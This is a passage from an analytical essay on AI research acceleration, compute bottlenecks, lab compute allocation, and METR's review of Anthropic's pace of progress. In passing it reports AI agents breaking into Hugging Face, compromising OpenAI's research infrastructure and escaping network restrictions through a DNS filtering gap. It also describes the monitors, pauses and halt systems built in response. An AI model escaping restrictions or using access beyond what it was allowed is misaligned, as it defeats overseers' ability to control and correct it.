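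Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a gain of only 3,360 times, while the earlier study found 22,000. If none of the missing progress depended on scale, the scale-dependent share would fall to about 72%. The curves also extend far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The researchers ran no experiments on better training data, which could have very different effects.

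Their results still show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, makes a Transformer twice as efficient at any size. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models then seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with size, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer doubles once and then stops growing. A forecaster who extends the 63% would predict years of rapid progress in methods even if nobody discovers anything new.

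If this pattern continues, a laboratory with fixed compute would lose much of its algorithmic progress as well as the benefit of larger runs. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because those were the methods they were looking for. A company that expects to have four times as much compute next year has little reason to develop a method that helps only at last year's size. If compute stopped growing, thousands of AI researchers would presumably look for methods that help without more of it.

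DeepSeek offers some support for this reading. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, and Josephson reports that its V3 model needed 2.8 million GPU hours for its final training run. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needed 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Neither figure includes the earlier experiments. A shortage of compute evidently led DeepSeek to find ways of using less, but Josephson adds that the most important of those methods work best at scale.

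Many researchers outside the big companies have long had few chips, which gave them good reason to look for methods that help small models. Yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a small scale, all the progress since the LSTM may have improved efficiency only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years. AI systems doing research might find methods these people missed, but people did look for them.

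Past trends can't settle how much progress depends on growing compute, because progress and compute rose steadily together. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. The model fits the constant growth of compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025, but it assumes that software alone can't drive a takeoff, so it can't be evidence against such a takeoff.

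### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the most detailed reply to the compute objection. One of its main arguments is that research needs experiments, and better software can let researchers run more of them on the same chips.

Suppose AI raises labour tenfold and also makes the code for experiments twice as efficient. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, research effort rises to 3.3 times its old level instead of 1.8, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. Each further doubling of efficiency doubles the ceiling again, though code can't become more efficient forever.

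AI could also choose its experiments better. A laboratory that tests 100 ideas for ten days each uses 1,000 days of computing. If it could recognise 90 of them as failures after two days, it would need only 280 days, and could test about 3.6 times as many ideas with the same computing. But some ideas look bad early and become good later, or look bad in small models and good in large ones. Stopping early would discard the sort of method that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable.

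Smaller experiments could save even more. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest, it can do a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size run would use. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model, but treat the usable fraction as fixed. An AI that was better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones would raise the number of useful experiments without new chips, and their pessimistic estimate would no longer imply a fixed limit.

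A sceptic can answer that more efficient software doesn't let researchers run more near-frontier experiments, because the frontier model becomes more capable too. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments has fallen substantially over the past decade, since training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress in algorithms doesn't seem to have slowed. That is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. Josephson objects that experiments laboratories now call small can still use hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal methods that work only at scale. If so, researchers don't need near-frontier experiments, but their smallest useful experiments may have to keep getting larger.

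Forethought also thinks the limits in standard economic models are implausibly low. Estimates from other industries imply that, with fixed compute, unlimited labour could make AI progress between 2 and 100 times as fast. Forethought doubts that the limit is below 10, because a practically unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could redesign every part of the process. In a survey it cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. These guesses concern the quality of researchers, which the industrial estimates leave out.

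Those estimates also usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of 2. Extending them to a thousandfold increase is very speculative, in either direction. Economists tend to find that labour and capital substitute for each other more easily over longer periods, possibly because firms invent new ways of working that make better use of whatever has become plentiful. Forethought expects fast-thinking AI to make such changes within days or weeks.

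It concludes that $\sigma$ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, so compute would make little difference early in a takeoff. This is true for a tenfold increase in labour, which raises effort 2.8 times at the lower value and 3.2 times at the higher one. But for a thousandfold increase, which Forethought still counts as early, the figures are 10 and 32. A takeoff at a third of the speed would still be fast, but the difference is substantial.

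Forethought's own forecast allows for a substantial chance that experiments will limit progress. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. For smaller jumps, Davidson and Houlden estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that software alone would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

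### Experiments about experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical data, and should now test the assumptions directly. Their most relevant proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. Random assignment would remove a serious problem with company data, which is that the laboratories with the most compute also tend to have the best researchers.

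A laboratory could give some teams AI tools that make them ten times as productive, others ten times the compute, and others both. With equal weights on labour and compute, both together should give ten times the research effort whatever the elasticity of substitution between them, $\sigma$, is. If faster labour alone gives 3.2 times the effort, $\sigma$ is about 1; if it gives 1.8 times, $\sigma$ is about 0.5. Research effort is hard to measure, though, because one team might find an excellent method by luck while another finds nothing. The trial would need many teams, and therefore a lot of compute.

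Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to take methods that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If most methods keep their advantage, a laboratory can do much of its research in small runs. A third set of experiments would separate gains due to better training data from gains due to better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill think a large role for data could make a software-driven takeoff less likely, though AI might also learn to produce better data.

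They don't expect these experiments to settle everything. Only a few companies can afford to test methods at the largest scale, and the results could still mislead anyone who puts them into the wrong model. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the article also appeared, doubted that such trials would add much to existing machine-learning research and suggested studying what prevents AI from automating the actual tasks. That would help predict when AI can replace researchers, but not how much those researchers could achieve on a fixed number of chips.

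Companies could make some progress without running a trial. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and different kinds of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Researchers could then use real figures for research compute instead of the constant one-third in Whitfill and Wu's data.

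## Who decides where a laboratory's compute goes

A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips has to choose which experiments to run, and people still make that choice. Lambert's third friction is that they always will, which his March essay on Interconnects called a very minor but permanent drag on the rate of improvement. The AI Futures Project's forecasts mostly leave this drag out, so the progress they predict is too fast if human control of compute slows a laboratory much more than Lambert thought in March.

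### How the chips divide up

The best public figures for a leading company are Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on running models for users and $1 billion on research, but its accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Adding training gives about $5 billion for research and development, of which final training runs cost about $500 million, or 10%.

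The guess about the accounts makes little difference, since the share was about 12% if the period was one year and about 8% if it was three. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The lowest figures give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. Even with the highest figures, most of the $5 billion went on something other than the final runs.

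One company in one year could be unusual, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that had published their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong:

| Company | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
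| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without one family of video models. The error bars are also wide. The table measures spending rather than computation, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

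Still, all three companies used most of their research compute for work other than the runs that produced released models. Much of the allocation therefore comes from many modest decisions about experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released, alongside a few very large ones.

Running AI agents is a new use of the same chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and it could now be 5% or 50%. Over the same period, OpenAI's internal use of agent tokens (the text fragments that models read and write) grew only about 22-fold. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. Newer models may have needed more compute per token, or the two figures may cover different groups of staff.

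Laboratories also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI still had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan in September, because its new Astra model was using so much capacity. By turning away paying customers, OpenAI chose not to take all the chips it could from research.

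### Who approves what

In an October 2025 interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described deciding who gets chips as "pain and suffering". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, the head of applications, split the chips between research and products, and research leaders then divided their share.

The strongest models also go through safety reviews. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for some danger, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

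By September 2026 OpenAI wanted to go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a laboratory should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. People would then have to make a formal decision during training as well as at the end.

Companies publish much less about how they approve small experiments, but spending figures suggest that individual researchers have a lot of freedom. By mid-August, the researcher at the 90th percentile at OpenAI was using more than $7,000 of agent tokens a day at customer prices, and an executive is unlikely to approve each day's spending. About 140 people spending at that rate would reach the $1 million a day that Lambert gives as the upper limit for early, local improvements.

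Teams within AI laboratories were competing for compute before AI agents began doing research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new safety team, Superalignment, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over the following four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. If a specific public promise couldn't protect one team's share, a good idea from an AI model probably won't guarantee the compute needed to test it either.

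### Good ideas that don't get chips

People who control research can slow it by backing the wrong projects, and commercial pressure is one reason they might. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that a larger training effort for GPT-5 would have taken more time, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of strong market pressure. The decision may have been sensible, since a product that arrives on time pays for more chips, but it wasn't based on which training run would teach the researchers most.

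A constant amount of waste would slow research but would not stop a self-improvement loop that was strong enough to accelerate. Waste that grows with the number of ideas is more serious. Anthropic reported in June that its staff, working with highly capable models, were producing far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company could pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and the value of the extra ideas depends on how well that person chooses.

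Take the earlier example in which the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and $m_n$ is how far the best of $n$ independent ideas stands above a typical one. Now suppose that the laboratory can test only one of them, and that leaders choose it by a rating whose correlation with true quality is $r$. The expected quality of their choice is

$$r\times m_n$$

Going from 10 ideas to 1,000 raises $m_n$ from 1.54 to 3.24. This improves the chosen idea by about 1.5 standard deviations if the judges are excellent ($r=0.9$), but by only 0.5 if they are poor ($r=0.3$). So if AI makes it easy to generate ideas without improving anyone's judgement, a laboratory with poor judges misses most of the benefit. A model that judges ideas better than people do would raise $r$ if the laboratory's managers listened to it.

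### Waiting for a decision

Decisions take time even when leaders always choose well. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to get from one model to the next, including two months for human decisions such as which changes to include and whether to approve the large training run. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the other four months shrink to 0.4 and the cycle takes 2.4 months.

| Speed of the other work | Length of the cycle | Share spent on decisions |
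|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | 33% |
| 2x | 4 months | 50% |
| 10x | 2.4 months | 83% |
| 100x | 2.04 months | 98% |

Speeding up the experimental work tenfold, from four months to 0.4, makes the whole cycle only 2.5 times as fast, because people still take two months to make decisions. This is an example of Amdahl's law. Before the speedup, making those decisions while experiments were running would have cut the cycle from six months to four. After the speedup, the same overlap saves only 0.4 months, and the cycle still takes two months.

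However, a laboratory can use its chips for other work while people think. OpenAI published an example. On 7 August, early tests suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

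Those three percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of these GPUs before the restriction and a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers found other uses for almost all the compute within a week, so a slow decision about one project mostly delays that project. The delay still matters if that project is the strongest model and the substitute work is on weaker ones, but the loss is smaller than it looks in the table, especially in a laboratory where experiments are the main bottleneck.

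Two months is also an assumption, because laboratories don't publish how long their large decisions take. Choosing between 40 promising proposals from colleagues is harder than stopping something in an emergency, when people can act fast. When an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

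AI also removes some organisational delays. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A researcher whose run breaks on Monday can now fix it that day instead of waiting until Thursday for help. Lambert's account might lead us to expect this kind of friction to last, because it comes from one group of people depending on another.

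Smaller human decisions are still common. Over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. If the person was asleep or in a meeting, the agent may have had to wait.

### Pauses and reviews

OpenAI has also deliberately slowed its own work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

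The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. The agent that caused it was searching for information when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach a public chatbot. Customers kept their service throughout. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI also decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one, so it lost more than the eleven days.

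Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, which supports Lambert's view that organisational friction is minor. But 25 days is also about a third of the 2.4-month cycle in the example. If safety incidents keep happening at the same rate per model, and models arrive more often, a laboratory that pauses for a fortnight after every incident will lose a growing share of its time.

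Monitoring has a running cost as well. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that covers all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. With an overhead of 20%, a laboratory can do about 83% as much of this work on the same chips. If its compute triples every year, it makes up the loss in

$$12\times\frac{\ln 1.2}{\ln 3}\approx 2\text{ months}$$

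so a permanent monitoring cost of this size is a small setback, unless the overhead rises as models get harder to watch.

Reviews could matter more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI acknowledges its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

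A late release doesn't necessarily slow self-improvement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If staff could use the earlier version for their own research in the meantime, the delay cost OpenAI revenue but didn't interrupt the self-improvement loop. The review before internal use can interrupt it, because that review keeps the new model away from the people building its successor.

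A company may not want to pause many times, because each pause can put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Anthropic argued in June that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a similar argument from OpenAI, which described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and proposed common rules requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability.

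Until such rules exist, the company that bears the losses from a pause also decides when to end it. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that OpenAI will resume work on a model with critical capabilities once the model's safeguards meet a standard that OpenAI has never published. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a pause ended because the problem was fixed or because a rival was catching up. This makes pauses hard to rely on when forecasting takeoff speed. They have worked so far when they meant a delay of a few weeks, but nobody knows whether they would hold if waiting meant losing the lead.

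### Investors and data centres

Some of these decisions are outside the laboratory's control. Lambert worried in September that companies preparing to sell stock would be unable to keep devoting the same portion of their compute to research. But the amount of compute for research can grow quickly even as its share of the total falls. If a company's compute triples in a year while research's share drops from 60% to 40%, its researchers still get twice as much compute as before. Their supply would shrink only if research's share fell below 20%.

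Investors can also push a company towards automation. In the video for Anthropic's share sale that Willison transcribed, Tom Brown said that Claude would be able to find ways of saving compute "entirely by itself", so the number of such savings would grow faster and faster. If shareholders buy because of that promise, managers who keep every experiment under human control will have to explain why.

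Cancelled data centres limit research more directly, because managers cannot allocate chips that the laboratory has nowhere to install. But a cancellation mostly removes compute that a laboratory would have had a year or more later, so it could shorten a long acceleration without doing much to prevent one that lasts six months. Companies can also partly make up for a shortage by renting compute. SpaceX, for example, leases some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

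### Would a laboratory let AI set the budget?

Believers in a fast takeoff can reply that competition will remove this delay. Two laboratories might both have AI that does research ten times as fast as people used to. If people at one still take two months to decide where compute goes in each cycle, it will complete five cycles a year. If the other lets a model decide immediately, it will complete 30. Even if the model's poorer choices halve the progress made in each cycle, the second laboratory will make three times as much progress over the year.

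This calculation assumes that the second laboratory has enough chips for 30 cycles. If both laboratories have only enough compute for five, deciding faster doesn't help the second one, and the model's poor choices leave it with half its rival's progress. Delegating decisions to the model therefore makes the most sense for cheap experiments and the least for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, because a laboratory can afford very few such runs and a month of careful thought costs little by comparison.

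It is also uncertain how good the models' choices would be. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, but on 129 moments selected because the person had gone off course. On another 127 moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both figures applied to the same model, the human choice would have to be weak in about two-thirds of cases for the model to win half the comparisons overall. These decisions were about what to try next in a single investigation, which is a different task from dividing a budget among competing teams.

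Laboratories have begun to let AI agents decide how to use compute on a small scale. In an open-ended safety project that Anthropic published in April, agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute on experiments they designed themselves. They closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so committing a huge training budget on the basis of that result would probably have been a mistake.

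In an example a little closer to a laboratory's main work, an OpenAI researcher asked GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train Luna, a smaller model in the same family, with a prompt that left many details unspecified. Sol found the training settings, picked suitable GPUs and launched the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* includes a correction from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, who said most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training. Liu thought the job would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks. That is a valuable saving, but people had already decided to create Luna and allocate chips to it.

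Neither company describes a model choosing between large projects. OpenAI states that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When it sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a very small fraction. That fraction may understate the agents' influence on decisions, because a decision takes very few words. An agent might write a million tokens of code for an experiment and only a hundred to recommend cancelling it, and a busy manager might follow the recommendation.

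On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that training jobs ran on. A model with authority over the cluster could have done much more damage, which gives managers a good reason to be careful. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement. Its refusal to delegate is therefore partly a judgement about safety, and better research taste alone wouldn't change it.

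The evidence supports Lambert's claim that people control the large budgets, but his description of the friction as permanent and minor is hard to sustain. In the original six-month cycle, removing the human decisions would make progress 1.5 times as fast. Once AI has made the rest of the work ten times faster, removing the same decisions would make progress six times as fast. A fixed delay takes up more of the cycle as the other work speeds up, which may be why Lambert was calling resource politics "a major factor" by September. The friction could stay minor if people keep only the few most expensive decisions and let agents make the rest. Those decisions would still limit how often a laboratory could start a very large run, but agents could get far more done between approvals.

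## Whether progress has sped up: the evidence from inside Anthropic

If people's decisions and slow experiments offset most of the gains from AI, researchers can work much faster without their models improving any faster. Checking whether this is happening requires records that laboratories keep private. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR look at a large part of its records.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR didn't ask to use Anthropic's unreleased models, but it saw their benchmark scores. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR dated these models by when most employees got access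 to them, so that it could put them on the same timeline as the public ones.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it matters whether METR was independent. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

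### From benchmark scores to a pace

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average of benchmark scores would be little use over several years, because models reach nearly 100% on the old tests and then have no room to improve. The index instead estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. In simplified form, the share of a benchmark that a model gets right is

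$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ sets how steeply scores rise. A model gets half the questions right when $C$ equals $D$. Harder tests can extend the scale upwards, as long as some models have taken both the old tests and the new ones.

METR compared the pace of Anthropic's progress on AECI before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by a forum user who redrew METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15, given METR's ratio.

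The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed those assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

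The range is so wide partly because models are nearing the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks. In the formula above, raising a score from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times the capability gain needed to raise it from 50% to 51%. A few badly written questions can therefore greatly change the estimated capability of a model that scores near the maximum.

METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

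Time horizons give a rough check from outside the company. Kinniment and colleagues found that they have recently doubled every 3.6 months, compared with the 131 days (4.3 months) that Tadepalli took from earlier data. That is only about 1.2 times as fast, which is closer to 1.4 than to 1.9. It doesn't directly contradict the internal evidence, because the tasks differ and time horizons come from public models.

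Based on AECI and the other evidence they saw, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It is unclear how much of this speedup carries over to open-ended work, because AECI contains mostly tasks with clear answers.

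### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts.

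The 80% is a much weaker number than the 1.9. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. One said that hiring was probably the biggest reason. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring, and another prefers an explanation that doesn't involve AI at all, although Anthropic redacted what it was. (Hiring can explain an acceleration only if the staff has grown faster than it used to, because steady growth was already part of the old trend.)

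Compute could also explain some of the acceleration, even though growth in training compute did not speed up. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, points out that METR's finding leaves out the chips that run agents and experiments. Tadepalli counts this research compute and estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

The interviews suggest how AI could have helped. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that implementing one now took almost no time with Claude Mythos Preview. Another described colleagues who could "spam 10 ideas" at a system of agents and see which ones worked.

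This is a real gain, but a laboratory can make it only once. Even when ideas take almost no work to implement, they take just as long to test. The researcher who described the change also guessed that the company was "just starting to fully switch over". Zinner argues that a laboratory still making the switch can keep getting more productive for a while without a better model. Rising productivity in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence for a feedback loop, unless it kept rising after everyone had changed how they worked.

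METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, so the loop isn't closed in Lambert's sense. Researchers did see "signs of life", however.

### Redactions and bottlenecks

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

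METR kept the right to disclose when a conclusion depended on something Anthropic had redacted, which makes it harder for a company to mislead readers by choosing what to remove. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. According to Brinsa, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to put an exact figure on AI's contribution. He accepted that the redactions would make the work harder for outsiders to check.

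METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The redactions weaken this finding the most, because readers can see almost none of the analysis behind it, and this is the question on which Lambert and the forecasters disagree most. Mowshowitz (2026) also regrets this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, although he takes the assessment as support for short timelines. Outsiders can't tell whether METR considered a shortage of experiment compute and found it unimportant, or just found no sign that it had started to slow progress.

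Anthropic has publicly described one bottleneck. According to Zinner, the number of code changes it merged each day rose from about 2,500 to over 30,000 between May and September, more than its system for storing and merging code could handle. Claude helped build a replacement, while a team of seven people made the design decisions and reviewed every change. Lambert is right that more automation produced new friction here, but the company removed it within months, partly with the same models that had caused it.

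### What Anthropic had said in August

METR's figures are higher than those Anthropic published in its August 2026 risk report, one of a series on the dangers of its own models. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic would start to worry about recursive self-improvement if the pace doubled "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", and that the company was less confident than before that the pace was still below this level. Anthropic was also using a stronger model than any it had released, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it.

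The private version's central estimate was closer to the threshold, at just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since the difference of 0.03 is small compared with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3.

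METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its review of the February report, METR had made the related criticism that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research.

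Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets the exact threshold. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold is crossed when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. She reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

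That may be right, but METR's baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best stretch before AI helped was 20% faster than METR's baseline, at 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent pace of 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast.

Anthropic stops slightly short of Cotra's conclusion. It said in an amended filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the definition, because of its estimates and expectations for future models "rather than our current models". Since the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, the distinction may not last long.

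### A jump, a faster pace or a rising pace

Progress could have doubled over the year in several ways, with very different implications for a takeoff. One unusually good model could have supplied the extra 14 points on AECI, after which progress would return to 15 points a year. The pace could have risen to 29 points a year in October 2025 and stayed there. Or it could have been rising all year. If it rose linearly from the old rate and averaged 1.9 times that rate, it would have reached 2.8 times the old rate by October 2026.

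The obvious candidate for a single jump is Mythos Preview, from April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more compute than the trend implies. Leaked information had described a new tier of models larger than Opus. If Anthropic did use extra compute, progress could slow again once compute returns to its trend. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks than for outside ones, which would exaggerate the jump.

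Scores for unreleased models make a one-time jump less plausible as the whole explanation. METR writes that the newest scores favour a lasting change in slope. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump could explain the public models' scores alone, but argues that it doesn't fit once the internal models are included. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

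Progress may have both jumped and sped up. When dprkay fitted a line with a jump at Mythos Preview and faster progress afterwards, it matched the data quite well, and the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model raised the ratio to 1.69. With so few models and such large error bars, it is probably impossible to choose between this line and METR's by looking at the graph.

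The public data are least informative about whether the pace is still rising. METR sees no clear evidence of continuous acceleration in AECI, but adds that other evidence, redacted by Anthropic, makes such acceleration more plausible. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. This guess, based on a handful of data points, would mean that the pace has been rising.

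### Linear on what scale?

Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential". On AECI, progress was already close to linear when almost everything behind it was growing exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues found that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. If the same conversion holds for AECI, these are the two trends in METR's assessment:

| Period | AECI points per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Effective compute doubles every |
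|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to October 2025 | 15 | 10x | 3.6 months |
| Since October 2025 | 29 | 87x | 1.9 months |

In both rows, growth is linear in AECI and exponential in effective compute, so the same models' progress can be described either way. After three years at the old pace, a laboratory would have gained 45 AECI points, and its effective compute would have grown a thousandfold. As dprkay notes, a steady rise in AECI also corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons.

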